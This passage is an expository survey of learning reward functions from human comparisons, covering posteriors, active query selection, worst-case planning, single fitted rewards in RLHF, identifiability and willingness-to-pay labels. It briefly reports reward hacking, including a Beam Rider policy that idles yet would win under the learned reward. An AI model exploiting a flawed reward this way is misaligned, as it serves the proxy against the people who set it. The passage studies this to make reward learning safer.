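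For a linear reward, the expected reward depends only on the average w, so a robot that only maximises expected reward behaves exactly like one that has settled on a single set of weights, the posterior mean. This mean depends on the convention for the length of w, as the size of a regret does, because longer candidates affect it more. The rest of the distribution is useful when the robot decides what to ask, or when its designer wants to know how badly a plan might turn out.

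### Removing the most volume

Sadigh and colleagues used the posterior to choose questions. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, sets the method out in full. The prior is uniform over the unit ball, meaning all weight vectors of length 1 or less. After each answer the program multiplies the density by the likelihood, without rescaling, so the total under the density falls. This fall is the volume removed. The program doesn't know the answer in advance, so it looks for the pair of trajectories that removes the most volume under the less helpful answer:

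max over pairs (A, B) of min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] },

where E averages over the sampled weights.

The logistic function is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. Products of log-concave functions are also log-concave, so the posterior never has several separate peaks, and efficient methods exist for sampling from it. In practice, Sadigh replaced the logistic factor with min(1, exp(w·(φ(winner) − φ(loser)))), which has a similar shape. The product of these factors always has a maximum at w = 0, so the sampler can start there instead of searching for a good starting point.

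Choosing the best next question without planning for later ones could in principle waste questions. Sadigh proves that this greedy method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With about three times as many questions, for example, it is guaranteed to remove at least 95% as much. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes that the program finds the best question each time, but the search is non-convex and may miss it. The proof also doesn't establish how much volume the best strategy removes, which may be almost none if the available trajectories differ very little.

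Sadigh tested the method in a driving simulation with five features: the road's edges, the lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. A simulated user compared trajectories using true weights hidden from the program. Sadigh measured success by the average cosine between the sampled weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights. Volume removal did significantly better than a method that drew two candidate sets of weights at random and showed the best trajectory for each. It also did better than searching a fixed list of pairs, but that advantage disappeared when the program could pick any feature differences without having to find trajectories that produced them.

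In the user study, each person answered ten questions and then rated three trajectories on a seven-point scale. One came from the learned weights, one from slightly altered weights and one from very different weights. People tended to prefer the trajectory from the learned weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could personalise a car. Sadigh attributes this to the features and the simulator. The study also started everyone from the same reference distribution instead of a uniform one, and ten answers may not have been enough to move the estimated weights far from it.

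### The question with two identical options

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the volume-removal objective. Let p be the robot's overall probability that the user picks A, averaged over the posterior. Whichever option the user picks, the expected share of volume removed is the probability of the other one, so the expected removal is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

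This is at most one half, which it reaches when p is one half. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, every possible user chooses at random, so p is exactly one half and no other question can score higher. But the robot learns nothing from the answer, because multiplying the density by one half everywhere removes half of the volume without changing the shape of the distribution.

A question can also reach p = ½ because half of the candidate users would certainly choose A and the other half would certainly choose B, in which case the answer eliminates half of the candidates. Volume removal gives both kinds of question the same score. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method had worked in earlier experiments because the search tended to stop at local optima, which are often more informative than the true maximum.

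They replaced volume with information gain:

I(w; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy measured in bits. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when one option is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the user will say. The second measures how unsure the user would be when choosing, averaged over the possible weights. The gain is 0 for identical options, because both terms are 1. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the clean split, where the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The best questions are therefore those that the user finds easy to answer but whose answers the robot can't predict.

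Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, and its greedy version has a similar guarantee. It also provides a stopping rule. The designer assigns each question Q a cost c(Q), and the robot asks the question with the largest information gain minus cost, I − c, stopping when the best score falls below zero. The proof that further questions wouldn't help relies on diminishing returns, since earlier answers can only reduce the information a later question is expected to add. If the best single question now scores −δ, a plan to ask ten more would score at most −10δ in total.

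To use the rule, the designer must express the cost in bits, but nobody knows how many bits a minute of a user's time is worth. For *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and applied it to 100 others. The robots stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

The simulations covered four tasks: a simple dynamical system, driving, tossing an object into baskets and reaching around obstacles with a robot arm. In all four, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to early questions. Adding an "about equal" button improved volume removal, partly because a question with identical options no longer scored highest, but information gain still performed better.

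Fifteen people then did the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve worked with a physical arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind per task, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the driving and tossing tasks they also preferred the final trajectory learned from those questions. The groups were small, but their ratings agreed with the simulations. The robot still relies on a model of human choice to predict which questions are easy, and its predictions will be wrong if the model is wrong about which differences people notice.

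### What an answer is worth

Information gain measures how much the robot learns about the weights. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that volume removal also aims to reduce uncertainty about the reward function. The designer can instead score a question by how it affects the robot's choice, as the regret-based methods do. With a posterior, this score is how much the expected reward rises if the robot gets the answer before choosing.

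For the coffee robot, choosing F without asking is worth 2.75 on average. Suppose the user answers "E or F?" without error. If the answer is F, t lies between 0.4 and 5/11, and if it is E, t lies between 5/11 and 0.5. In either case, the option the user names is worth 2.864 on average. Asking therefore raises expected reward by about 0.11. If interrupting the user lowers reward by more than that, the robot should deliver the coffee without asking.

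This value can be zero even for an informative question. A comparison that cut the interval at 0.405 would give 0.29 bits, but F would have the highest expected reward after either answer, so asking wouldn't improve the delivery.

Both measures fall when the user makes mistakes. The table applies the Bradley-Terry model to "E or F?", starting each time with t spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.5. It gives rewards in the original units, with weights that add up to 1.

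| How the user answers "E or F?" | Information gain (bits) | Rise in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without error | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| As if the weights were ten times as long | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| With the original weights | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |

In the last row, the user answers almost at random, and the answer barely changes the average t. So whether the question is worth asking depends heavily on how consistent the designer assumes the user is.

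For a robot that acts over many steps, this calculation is usually impractical, because the designer would need to compute the best policy after every possible answer to every possible question. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, treat the value of information as intractable for this reason. They instead look for hypothetical behaviours on which several reward models disagree.

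### Posteriors for games and curved rewards

The experiments so far used a handful of hand-designed features. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to Atari games, where the input is a screen of pixels. Earlier Bayesian methods that learn from demonstrations must find the best behaviour under each reward they sample, which for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training per reward. Learning from comparisons avoids this step, because checking a reward against them only requires adding up the reward along each recorded trajectory.

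Brown and colleagues first trained a neural network to compress each screen into 64 features, using tasks such as predicting the player's action from two successive screens. They froze the network and treated only the weights w on those features as unknown. Each trajectory could then be represented by its 64 feature totals, so testing a new w took a few multiplications. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which give 66 pairs, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The rankings came from the true game scores, so the main tests don't show how human mistakes affect the method.

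Agents trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games, and in three of them they beat an earlier method that fits a single reward. In the racing game Enduro, they scored 488, compared with 135 for agents trained on the most probable reward. The most probable reward did slightly better in two other games.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats only the last layer as uncertain, but for language models. It puts a distribution over that layer's weights in the reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers.

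Another extension drops the weighted sum. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, give the example of a mini-golf robot whose user likes each of eight targets to a different degree. A linear reward would need several features to express this, such as the distance to each target, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

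Bıyık and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a distribution over whole functions, as their prior. The rewards of any finite set of trajectories then follow a joint bell-curve distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly each pair is correlated. The correlation falls as the squared distance between two trajectories' features grows, so learning that someone likes one shot raises the expected reward of similar shots. Comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level, so they set the reward to zero at an arbitrary reference point. They assume bell-curve noise in the answers and choose questions by information gain, as before.

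In simulated driving and tossing tasks, the robot learned more from questions chosen this way than from random ones. The Gaussian process could also represent a curved true reward, which a linear reward on the same features couldn't. The method is practical only with a small number of features, so the designer still has to choose them well.

### When the prior makes the decision

The main objection is that the prior settles whatever the answers leave open. Two error-free answers rule out every t outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, but they are equally probable for every t inside it. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the prior by the same number throughout the interval, which leaves the relative probabilities there unchanged. A designer who thinks t is equally likely to be in either half of the interval chooses F. A second designer, who thinks the upper half is more likely by three to two,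 gets an average t of 0.455 and chooses E. The two designers would still disagree however many times they heard the same error-free answers.

A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a distribution that is uniform in one quantity can be uneven in another. The designer could describe the same users by how much speed they would give up for one unit of care, which ranges from 1 to 1.5 over the interval. A uniform prior over that exchange rate gives an average t of 0.446, while a uniform prior over t gives 0.45. The robot would choose F in both cases, but only because both averages are below 5/11.

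The kernel of a Gaussian process is a much stronger assumption of the same kind, because it determines the expected reward of any shot that is unlike those the user has compared. Brown and colleagues also relied on their prior. Many rewards fitted the rankings equally well, so they excluded any that gave the worst demonstration a negative total. That may favour rewards that are slightly positive at every moment of play, whatever the player does.

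The usual reply is to base the prior on evidence. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) starts from demonstrations, which are informative but often of poor quality in robotics, and then refines the result with comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses an informed prior that is narrow for some weights and flat for others. Choosing questions by information gain then directs them to the features whose weights are still uncertain. This saves questions if the narrow part of the prior is right, but if it is wrong, the robot will rarely ask the questions that would reveal the mistake, because their expected information gain is low.

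These replies work best when there are many earlier users or a good demonstration from the current one. For a new kind of choice with neither, the prior is a guess, and the worst-case rule at least avoids treating that guess as knowledge.

### Guarding against the worst part of the posterior

A designer who only partly trusts the prior can have the robot score each plan by its average reward over the fraction α of the posterior that is worst for that plan, then choose the plan with the highest score. This criterion is called conditional value at risk in finance and safe reinforcement learning. With α = 1 it is the ordinary expected reward, and as α approaches zero it approaches maximin.

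For t spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.5, the average reward over the worst fraction α is 2.4 + 0.3α for E, 2.5 + 0.25α for F and 2.6 for G. The robot chooses G if α is below 40% and F if it is above. Applying the criterion to regret instead of reward lowers this threshold to about 24%. So the designer has to choose how cautious to be. The prior still matters, because it determines which users make up the worst 40%, but a small change in it affects a cautious robot less. The second designer's three-to-two prior moved the averaging robot from F to E, while a robot maximizing the average over the worst 10% would choose G under either prior.

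Brown and colleagues used a simpler version, value at risk. They computed a policy's total reward under every sampled w, sorted the results and took the 5th percentile. If the posterior is right, the policy's true value has a 95% probability of being above this figure. This takes little computation when the reward is linear, because the same average feature totals can be used to score the policy under every sample.

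In the shooting game Beam Rider, the lower bounds and the average predicted rewards both ranked four ordinary policies correctly. Brown and colleagues then added a policy that did nothing until the game timed out after almost 100,000 steps. Its true score was 0, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best ordinary policy. A robot that maximised expected reward would therefore have chosen to do nothing. The policy ranked last by its lower bound, the 5th percentile, which was −1,557 compared with 7.9 for the weakest ordinary policy.

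The bound was less helpful in Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock out rows of bricks. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, about ten times the score of the best ordinary policy. Its lower bound was −370, because no demonstration had reached the upper rows and the rankings did not rule out that hitting them was bad. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 and had a lower bound of 1.0. Choosing a policy by its lower bound would therefore have meant rejecting the one with the highest score.

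Brown and colleagues corrected this by adding one run of each policy to the rankings. They placed the high-scoring policy above all the demonstrations and the policy that never released the ball below them, then sampled again. The lower bound rose to 289 for the first policy and fell to −13.5 for the second. A behaviour with a high average but a low bound can therefore be worth asking a person about before rejecting it.

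Brown and colleagues warn that the bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior properly and the preferences are accurate. A missing feature is the hardest of these problems to notice. If none of the 64 features captures something that people care about, every sampled reward omits it, and the sampled rewards can all assign nearly the same value to a policy that people would hate.

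## Fitting a single reward function

Worst-case rules and posteriors take a lot of computation, and they depend on things the user never supplied, such as a prior or a convention for the length of w. Most systems avoid this work by fitting one reward function to the answers and treating it as the true one. RLHF for language models normally works this way. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI fitted one reward model to people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao describe in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023).

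### Maximum likelihood

The usual way to fit the reward is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With a uniform prior, these weights are the peak of the posterior, and the program does not use the rest of the distribution.

For the coffee robot, with weights that add up to 1, the probability of the two answers peaks at about t = 0.43, so the robot picks F. But the peak is very flat, with a probability of 0.324 at t = 0.42 and 0.317 at t = 0.48, about 2% lower. A user with t = 0.48 prefers E and loses 0.28 if the robot picks F.

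If the program can also change the length of w, there is no peak. Both answers agree with every t inside the interval, so lengthening w always pushes both probabilities closer to 1. The designer has to cap the length, as Zhu and colleagues do, or penalise it. The cap affects the fitted t, which moves from 0.43 to 0.453 if the weights add up to 10 instead of 1. As the cap rises further, the fitted t approaches 5/11, which happens to be the value at which E and F tie. The robot still chooses F each time, but the margin shrinks towards zero.

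### The case for committing to one

The best argument for fitting a single reward function is that it works for reward models too large for the other methods. The same procedure can fit a linear reward or a neural network with billions of parameters, and the designer then needs to train only one policy. By contrast, minimax regret was slow to compute even for rewards with eight dimensions.

More data also helps. Zhu and colleagues show that the error in the fitted weights is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring a term for the confidence level, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. If the user's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, even repeating an old question is useful. A user with t = 0.42 picks A over B 52% of the time and a user with t = 0.48 picks A 60% of the time, so a few hundred independent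 answers would usually distinguish them.

This bound measures error only in directions in which the compared options differed, so weights in other directions can stay wrong however many comparisons there are. Zhu and colleagues also construct problems in which a policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any n above 1. More data therefore improves the fitted weights without always improving the policy. Answers that rarely appear in the data have unreliable scores, and picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by accident. A pessimistic policy, which lowers the scores of rarely seen answers, has a loss that shrinks towards zero on the same problems.

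Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give a good reply to this objection. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference policy, typically the language model before reinforcement learning. With this penalty, the best policy for a reward function f has the form

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(η·f(answer)),

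where π₀ is the reference policy and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If f lies between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^η times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so an accidentally high score can do only limited damage. Wu and colleagues prove that a developer can then use the maximum-likelihood fit as it is, with no pessimism. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best value grows in proportion to 1/ε, provided that the true preference model is among the candidates and the data cover the best policy well enough. In their simulations, this simple method performed about as well as more elaborate ones.

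The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty does. For a system that collects comparisons while it learns, the bound on total loss includes a factor of e^η, which is about 2.7 when η is 1 and 22,000 when η is 10. The "best value" also counts staying close to the reference policy as part of the goal. The penalty makes a wrong reward less harmful by reducing the influence of any reward, including a correct one. Suppose the coffee robot's reference policy picks E, F and G equally often, and η = 1. Fitting t = 0.42 makes the robot choose F 41% of the time and E 28%, while fitting t = 0.48 makes it choose E 40% of the time and F 30%. For a user whose true t is 0.48, the wrong fit lowers the average reward by only 0.03 compared with the right one. But even with the right fit, the average reward is 0.17 lower than if the robot always chose E.

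The last argument is that many reward functions differ in ways that have no practical effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves this for one common case. Suppose one reward function gives every answer to a cooking question five more points than another does. People compare answers to the same prompt, so the extra points cancel and both functions predict the same choices. The language model can't choose which prompt it receives, so both functions also lead to the same best policy, and a developer loses nothing by fitting either one.

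### Which differences are harmless

Whether this argument extends to other differences depends on the feedback and on what the developer will do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact test. They treat a kind of feedback as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce, assuming an unlimited supply. Reward functions that produce the same data form a class, and no learner can tell them apart from that feedback alone. They treat the intended use as another function, g, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

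f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, the use must treat everything in the class alike.

The same test applies to the coffee robot's two answers. If the next errand offered A, B, C and D again, C would be best or tied for best at every t from 0.4 to 0.5, so the robot could safely fit any of those values. If it offered E, F and G instead, t = 0.42 and t = 0.48 would lead to different choices, so the test would fail.

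Skalse and colleagues worked out the classes for many kinds of feedback. In the table, a transition is a step from one state to another, and shaping adds a bonus to the reward on entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, adjusted for discounting. The bonuses cancel over a complete trajectory, apart from a constant.

| Feedback, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
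|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the overall scale and rewards for impossible transitions, and more in some environments | Not always |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | Overall scale, shaping, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
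| Demonstrations of optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited | Yes |

In a fixed environment, the claim that leftover ambiguity is harmless holds up fairly well. The exception is that error-free comparisons may not determine the best action when actions have uncertain results. Knowing that a user ranks a fast delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above a spill, doesn't settle whether to take a route that might end in either a fast delivery or a spill. Bradley-Terry comparisons do better because the rate of mistakes indicates the size of each difference in reward, but only if people make mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

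Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer, and fitted a separate reward for each objective. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which fitted reward belongs to which objective. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well, because the rewards can be mixed together by a kind of rotation. In both cases, the size of the conflict between objectives is also unknown. The total over all objectives is the same for every set that fits, so a developer can use any of them to find the policy with the highest total, but not to learn how a policy scores on safety.

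### What the ambiguity costs

The test by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli point out that it can fail over a trivial difference. Suppose one feasible reward gives 1 to the first of two actions and 0 to the second, while another gives 1 − Δ to the first and 1 to the second. The rewards disagree about the best action, so the test fails even when Δ is 0.01. Yet a system that takes the first action never loses more than 0.01. (They suggest that mixing the two actions equally would be better still, but this would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ).)

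Lazzati and Metelli's framework replaces the yes or no with a number. Each piece of feedback constrains the true reward, whether it is a comparison, a demonstration by someone known to be nearly optimal, or a statement such as "this step is worth 80% of that whole trajectory". They also introduce comparisons between policies. For example, a person watches many drives by two drivers and says who drives better.

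They describe a use by the set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. In planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. If the aim is to measure how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, x is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference in reward. The system should choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss, and the size of that loss,

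I = min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x),

is what Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. For planning, choosing this way is minimax regret. The coffee robot's two answers have an uninformativeness of 0.4 for choosing one of E, F and G, and 0 for choosing one of A, B, C and D.

A designer can compare this number with the loss they are willing to accept. If the number is too large, they can collect more feedback or make a stronger assumption about the feedback they have, for example that a demonstrator was perfect instead of nearly perfect. A stronger assumption never raises the uninformativeness, but if it is false, the true loss can be larger than the number. Like minimax regret, the number depends on how the designer limits the size of rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli keep between 0 and 1.

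### A robust reward that contradicts the answers

Sometimes the output has to be a reward function, perhaps because another program will do the planning. Lazzati and Metelli show that the most robust choice may then lie outside the feasible set. As far as they know, all earlier work had looked for a reward inside it.

In the coffee robot example, the only weights that make G, the minimax-regret choice, the best of the three plans are negative on both features. With −1 on speed and −1.2 on care, for example, E and F are each worth −6 and G is worth −5.72. A planner given these weights would make the most cautious choice on this errand, but the weights also rank B above A and D above C, which contradicts both of the user's answers. They misrepresent what the user wants and would be a very poor guide to any other errand.

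How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like a distance, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the robust reward can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary feasible one. Regret doesn't behave like a distance, and the gain can be much larger. Suppose the feedback establishes only that a certain policy is optimal. A constant reward function fits this feedback because it makes every policy optimal, but a system optimizing it could choose the worst policy available. Optimizing a reward function that makes the demonstrated policy the only optimal one would incur no regret.

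Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M in the feasible set, then returns the midpoint, (m + M)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. To find m and M, it alternates between adjusting the reward and raising a penalty on any constraint that the reward violates. The data and steps it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as some reward satisfies every constraint with room to spare. For the coffee robot, E minus F ranges from −0.6 to 0.5, so the midpoint is −0.05 and the error is at most 0.55. An arbitrary feasible t could be wrong by up to 1.1.

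In the Rob-ReL experiment, a simulated person called Alice valued three items on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much more she valued always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, while the error of an arbitrary feasible reward could have been about 1.64. The interval contains zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred, and reporting only a single fitted reward would have hidden this. The experiment has only three unknown values and uses exact knowledge of the policies and the road, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how it would perform on a large problem. Rob-ReL also doesn't choose policies, which is harder and is what most developers need to do.

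### Predicting answers without learning the weights

A developer can check a fitted reward by holding back some comparisons and seeing whether it predicts them. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that a reward can pass this test even when the developer has learned almost nothing about the weights. They study rewards like the coffee robot's, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and they distinguish between predicting the answers to new pairs from the same source and recovering the weights themselves.

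If people make no mistakes, the number of comparisons needed to predict their answers grows in proportion to the number of features and in inverse proportion to the error rate the developer will accept. But for some sources of pairs, no finite number of comparisons is enough to recover the weights. The proof uses pairs in which one option is better on every feature. If the coffee robot's designer only asked users to compare options like (4, 2) and (1, 1), every user would choose the first option. Models with t = 0 and t = 1 would both predict every answer correctly, but the model with t = 0 would choose F and the model with t = 1 would choose E.

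Mistakes make prediction harder, especially if the source mostly produces nearly identical pairs, because the answers are then close to coin flips. But Ge and colleagues point out that mistakes of a known form can make the weights easier to recover. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user with t = 0 chooses (4, 2) over (1, 1) about 73% of the time, and a user with t = 1 does so 95% of the time, so a developer can infer t from the rate even though (4, 2) is always the better option. This is why Zhu and colleagues could prove that maximum likelihood recovers the weights in the directions the data cover. A developer who doesn't trust the model's error rates can't rely on this result.

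Choosing which questions to ask helps more reliably. Ge and colleagues give a procedure that halves the remaining range of possible weights one dimension at a time. With m features and no mistaken answers, it recovers the weights to within ε after a number of questions proportional to m·log(√m/ε). To handle mistakes, it repeats each question and takes the majority answer. They note that RLHF developers often select their pairs carefully, which is closer to choosing questions than to using whatever comparisons arrive.

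### Using the reward somewhere new

A reward function is supposed to guide behaviour in settings where nobody has given feedback. But ambiguity that made no difference in the old setting can matter a lot in a new one. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for demonstrations. Suppose the coffee robot learns from demonstrations that pushing a door is worth 1 on average, in an office where the door opens half the time. A reward of 2 when it opens and 0 when it doesn't would fit, and so would 0 and 2, or 100 and −98. In another office, where the door opens nine times out of ten, pushing it would be worth 1.8, 0.2 and 80.2 on average under these three rewards, respectively. In general, wherever the new environment behaves differently, the fitted reward could imply any value.

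This result holds only if rewards depend on what happens after an action. It also doesn't apply to comparisons of individual trajectories, because the person sees whether the door opened. But comparisons don't determine the rewards for transitions that were unreachable in the old office, and some of these may be reachable in the new one.

Experiments show less extreme versions of the problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards that three methods inferred from behaviour in an open grid. In a new grid with some squares blocked, a policy planned with the true reward scored −1.250, while policies planned with the inferred rewards scored −1.252, −1.324 and −1.355. Reusing the old policy without learning any reward scored −1.285, better than two of the three. The best method assumed, reasonably in this case, that the reward had a simple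 structure.

Accuracy on held-back comparisons doesn't reliably show which learned rewards will transfer to new tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes reward models trained on 6,000 simulated comparisons from three robot-arm tasks, where each comparison included a reason for the preference. Two models designed to use the reasons were about as accurate as the two baselines on the training tasks, but did better on a new pick-and-place task. The reasons gave these models information about which features mattered, and the training tasks hadn't tested whether a model had that information.

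A designer who has to take one reward into a new setting need not choose it arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the arbitrary choice a best-case method, because it is sure to work only if the fitted reward is the true one. They now think worst-case planning may be too conservative, and recommend the policy that does best on average over a bounded part of the feasible set. Planning with the reward at the centre of that part produces this policy. However, the choice of bounds acts as a prior. They show that the usual prior, uniform over a box of rewards, makes some demonstrated policies more likely than others before any data arrive.

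One fitted reward is therefore enough when the system will face choices much like the ones people compared, or when every feasible reward leads to nearly the same behaviour. Chatbot developers can often reasonably argue that the first condition holds, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy helps keep it true. Their case is much weaker if they use the same reward for a new task or treat it as a measure of how much people benefit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating it as such a measure. The comparisons determine reward differences only for the kinds of options they cover, so RLHF can use a fitted reward to produce a useful policy even if that reward doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

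## Asking people how much better, not only which is better

Worst-case planning, posteriors and single fitted rewards are all ways of analysing people's judgements about which of two options is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that for language models these judgements don't contain enough information. Training that improves a chatbot's responses to some prompts often makes its responses to others worse, so the developer needs to know whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another. People don't provide that information when they only compare two responses to the same prompt.

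### Identical answers, different best models

Suppose a careful chatbot and a polished chatbot differ on three prompts. On one, the careful chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error that the polished one makes. On the other two, the polished chatbot writes in a slightly better style. Each comparison records only which response is better, so the polished chatbot wins two out of three. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the careful chatbot is better by 99.6 in total.

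Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only people's judgments of which answer is better can find the best available model for every possible preference. A simple version of their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a cooking question. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 gives the better cooking answer. Two possible developers, Ana and Ben, agree about which answer is better for every prompt. Ana cares more about the medical question, so she prefers model 1 overall. Ben cares more about the cooking question, so he prefers model 2. However many pairs of answers they compare, Ana and Ben produce identical data. An algorithm that sees only this data must pick the same model for both of them, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

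The result applies to posteriors and worst-case rules as much as to RLHF. At best, a cautious method can report uncertainty about which model is better.

The theorem also shows how far the earlier argument about harmless differences extends. Adding five points to every answer to a cooking question is still harmless. Whitfill and Slocum assume that preferences over models obey the standard axioms of expected utility, which makes a model's value a sum over prompts. They then show that two reward functions express the same preferences over models only if

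r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and answer y. The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the positive multiplier a has to be the same for all of them. Multiplying the rewards for medical prompts alone by 500 can change which model is best, yet it leaves every comparison as it was.

The coffee robot partly avoids this problem because the same two weights apply to every errand, so an answer about A and B also gives information about E and F. In the theorem, no shared weights connect the prompts, so the importance of each can vary freely. A developer who assumes such a connection can infer more, but the sizes then come from the assumption.

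The theorem would matter little if training could improve every answer at once. To check whether it can, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO). The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons it ended higher than it started. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer, but it does suggest that training trades some prompts off against others. The theorem covers only error-free comparisons within one prompt, and the next section is about whether mistakes, bundles or lotteries can reveal how much better one answer is than another.

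### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. A labeler ranks two answers and enters the most they would spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from answer y to answer y′ on prompt x, the program chooses the reward function r that minimises

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

The fitted difference in reward between the two answers has to match the stated amount, so a $100 improvement affects the reward function much more than a 20-cent one.

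With enough data to cover every prompt and every pair of answers, maximising the average of this reward finds the best available model. The proof assumes that value is linear in money, so an improvement that someone would buy for $5 has to be worth exactly five improvements that they would buy for $1 each. (Ratings from 1 to 5 lack this property, because a 5 need not be worth five 1s.) Linearity is plausible for small sums but less so for large ones, because people can't offer more than they have. Labelers with limited budgets may therefore understate the size of the most serious errors, which the method is meant to find.

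Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. In some cases, instead of using money, they valued an improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. If that is right, the extra time is not much of an objection.

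To test whether the amounts contained real information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on the amounts and another on the comparisons alone, and used both to predict held-out amounts. The model trained on amounts had 56% less squared error. The test favours that model because it was trained to minimise squared error, but it could hardly have done so much better if the amounts were pure noise.

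### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum call their version of DPO cardinal DPO, or CDPO. It replaces the usual loss with the squared error above.

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge which model was better overall. CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The last two percentages add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as right for both methods. The 48 cases therefore include 12 ties, 32 cases in which only CDPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was.

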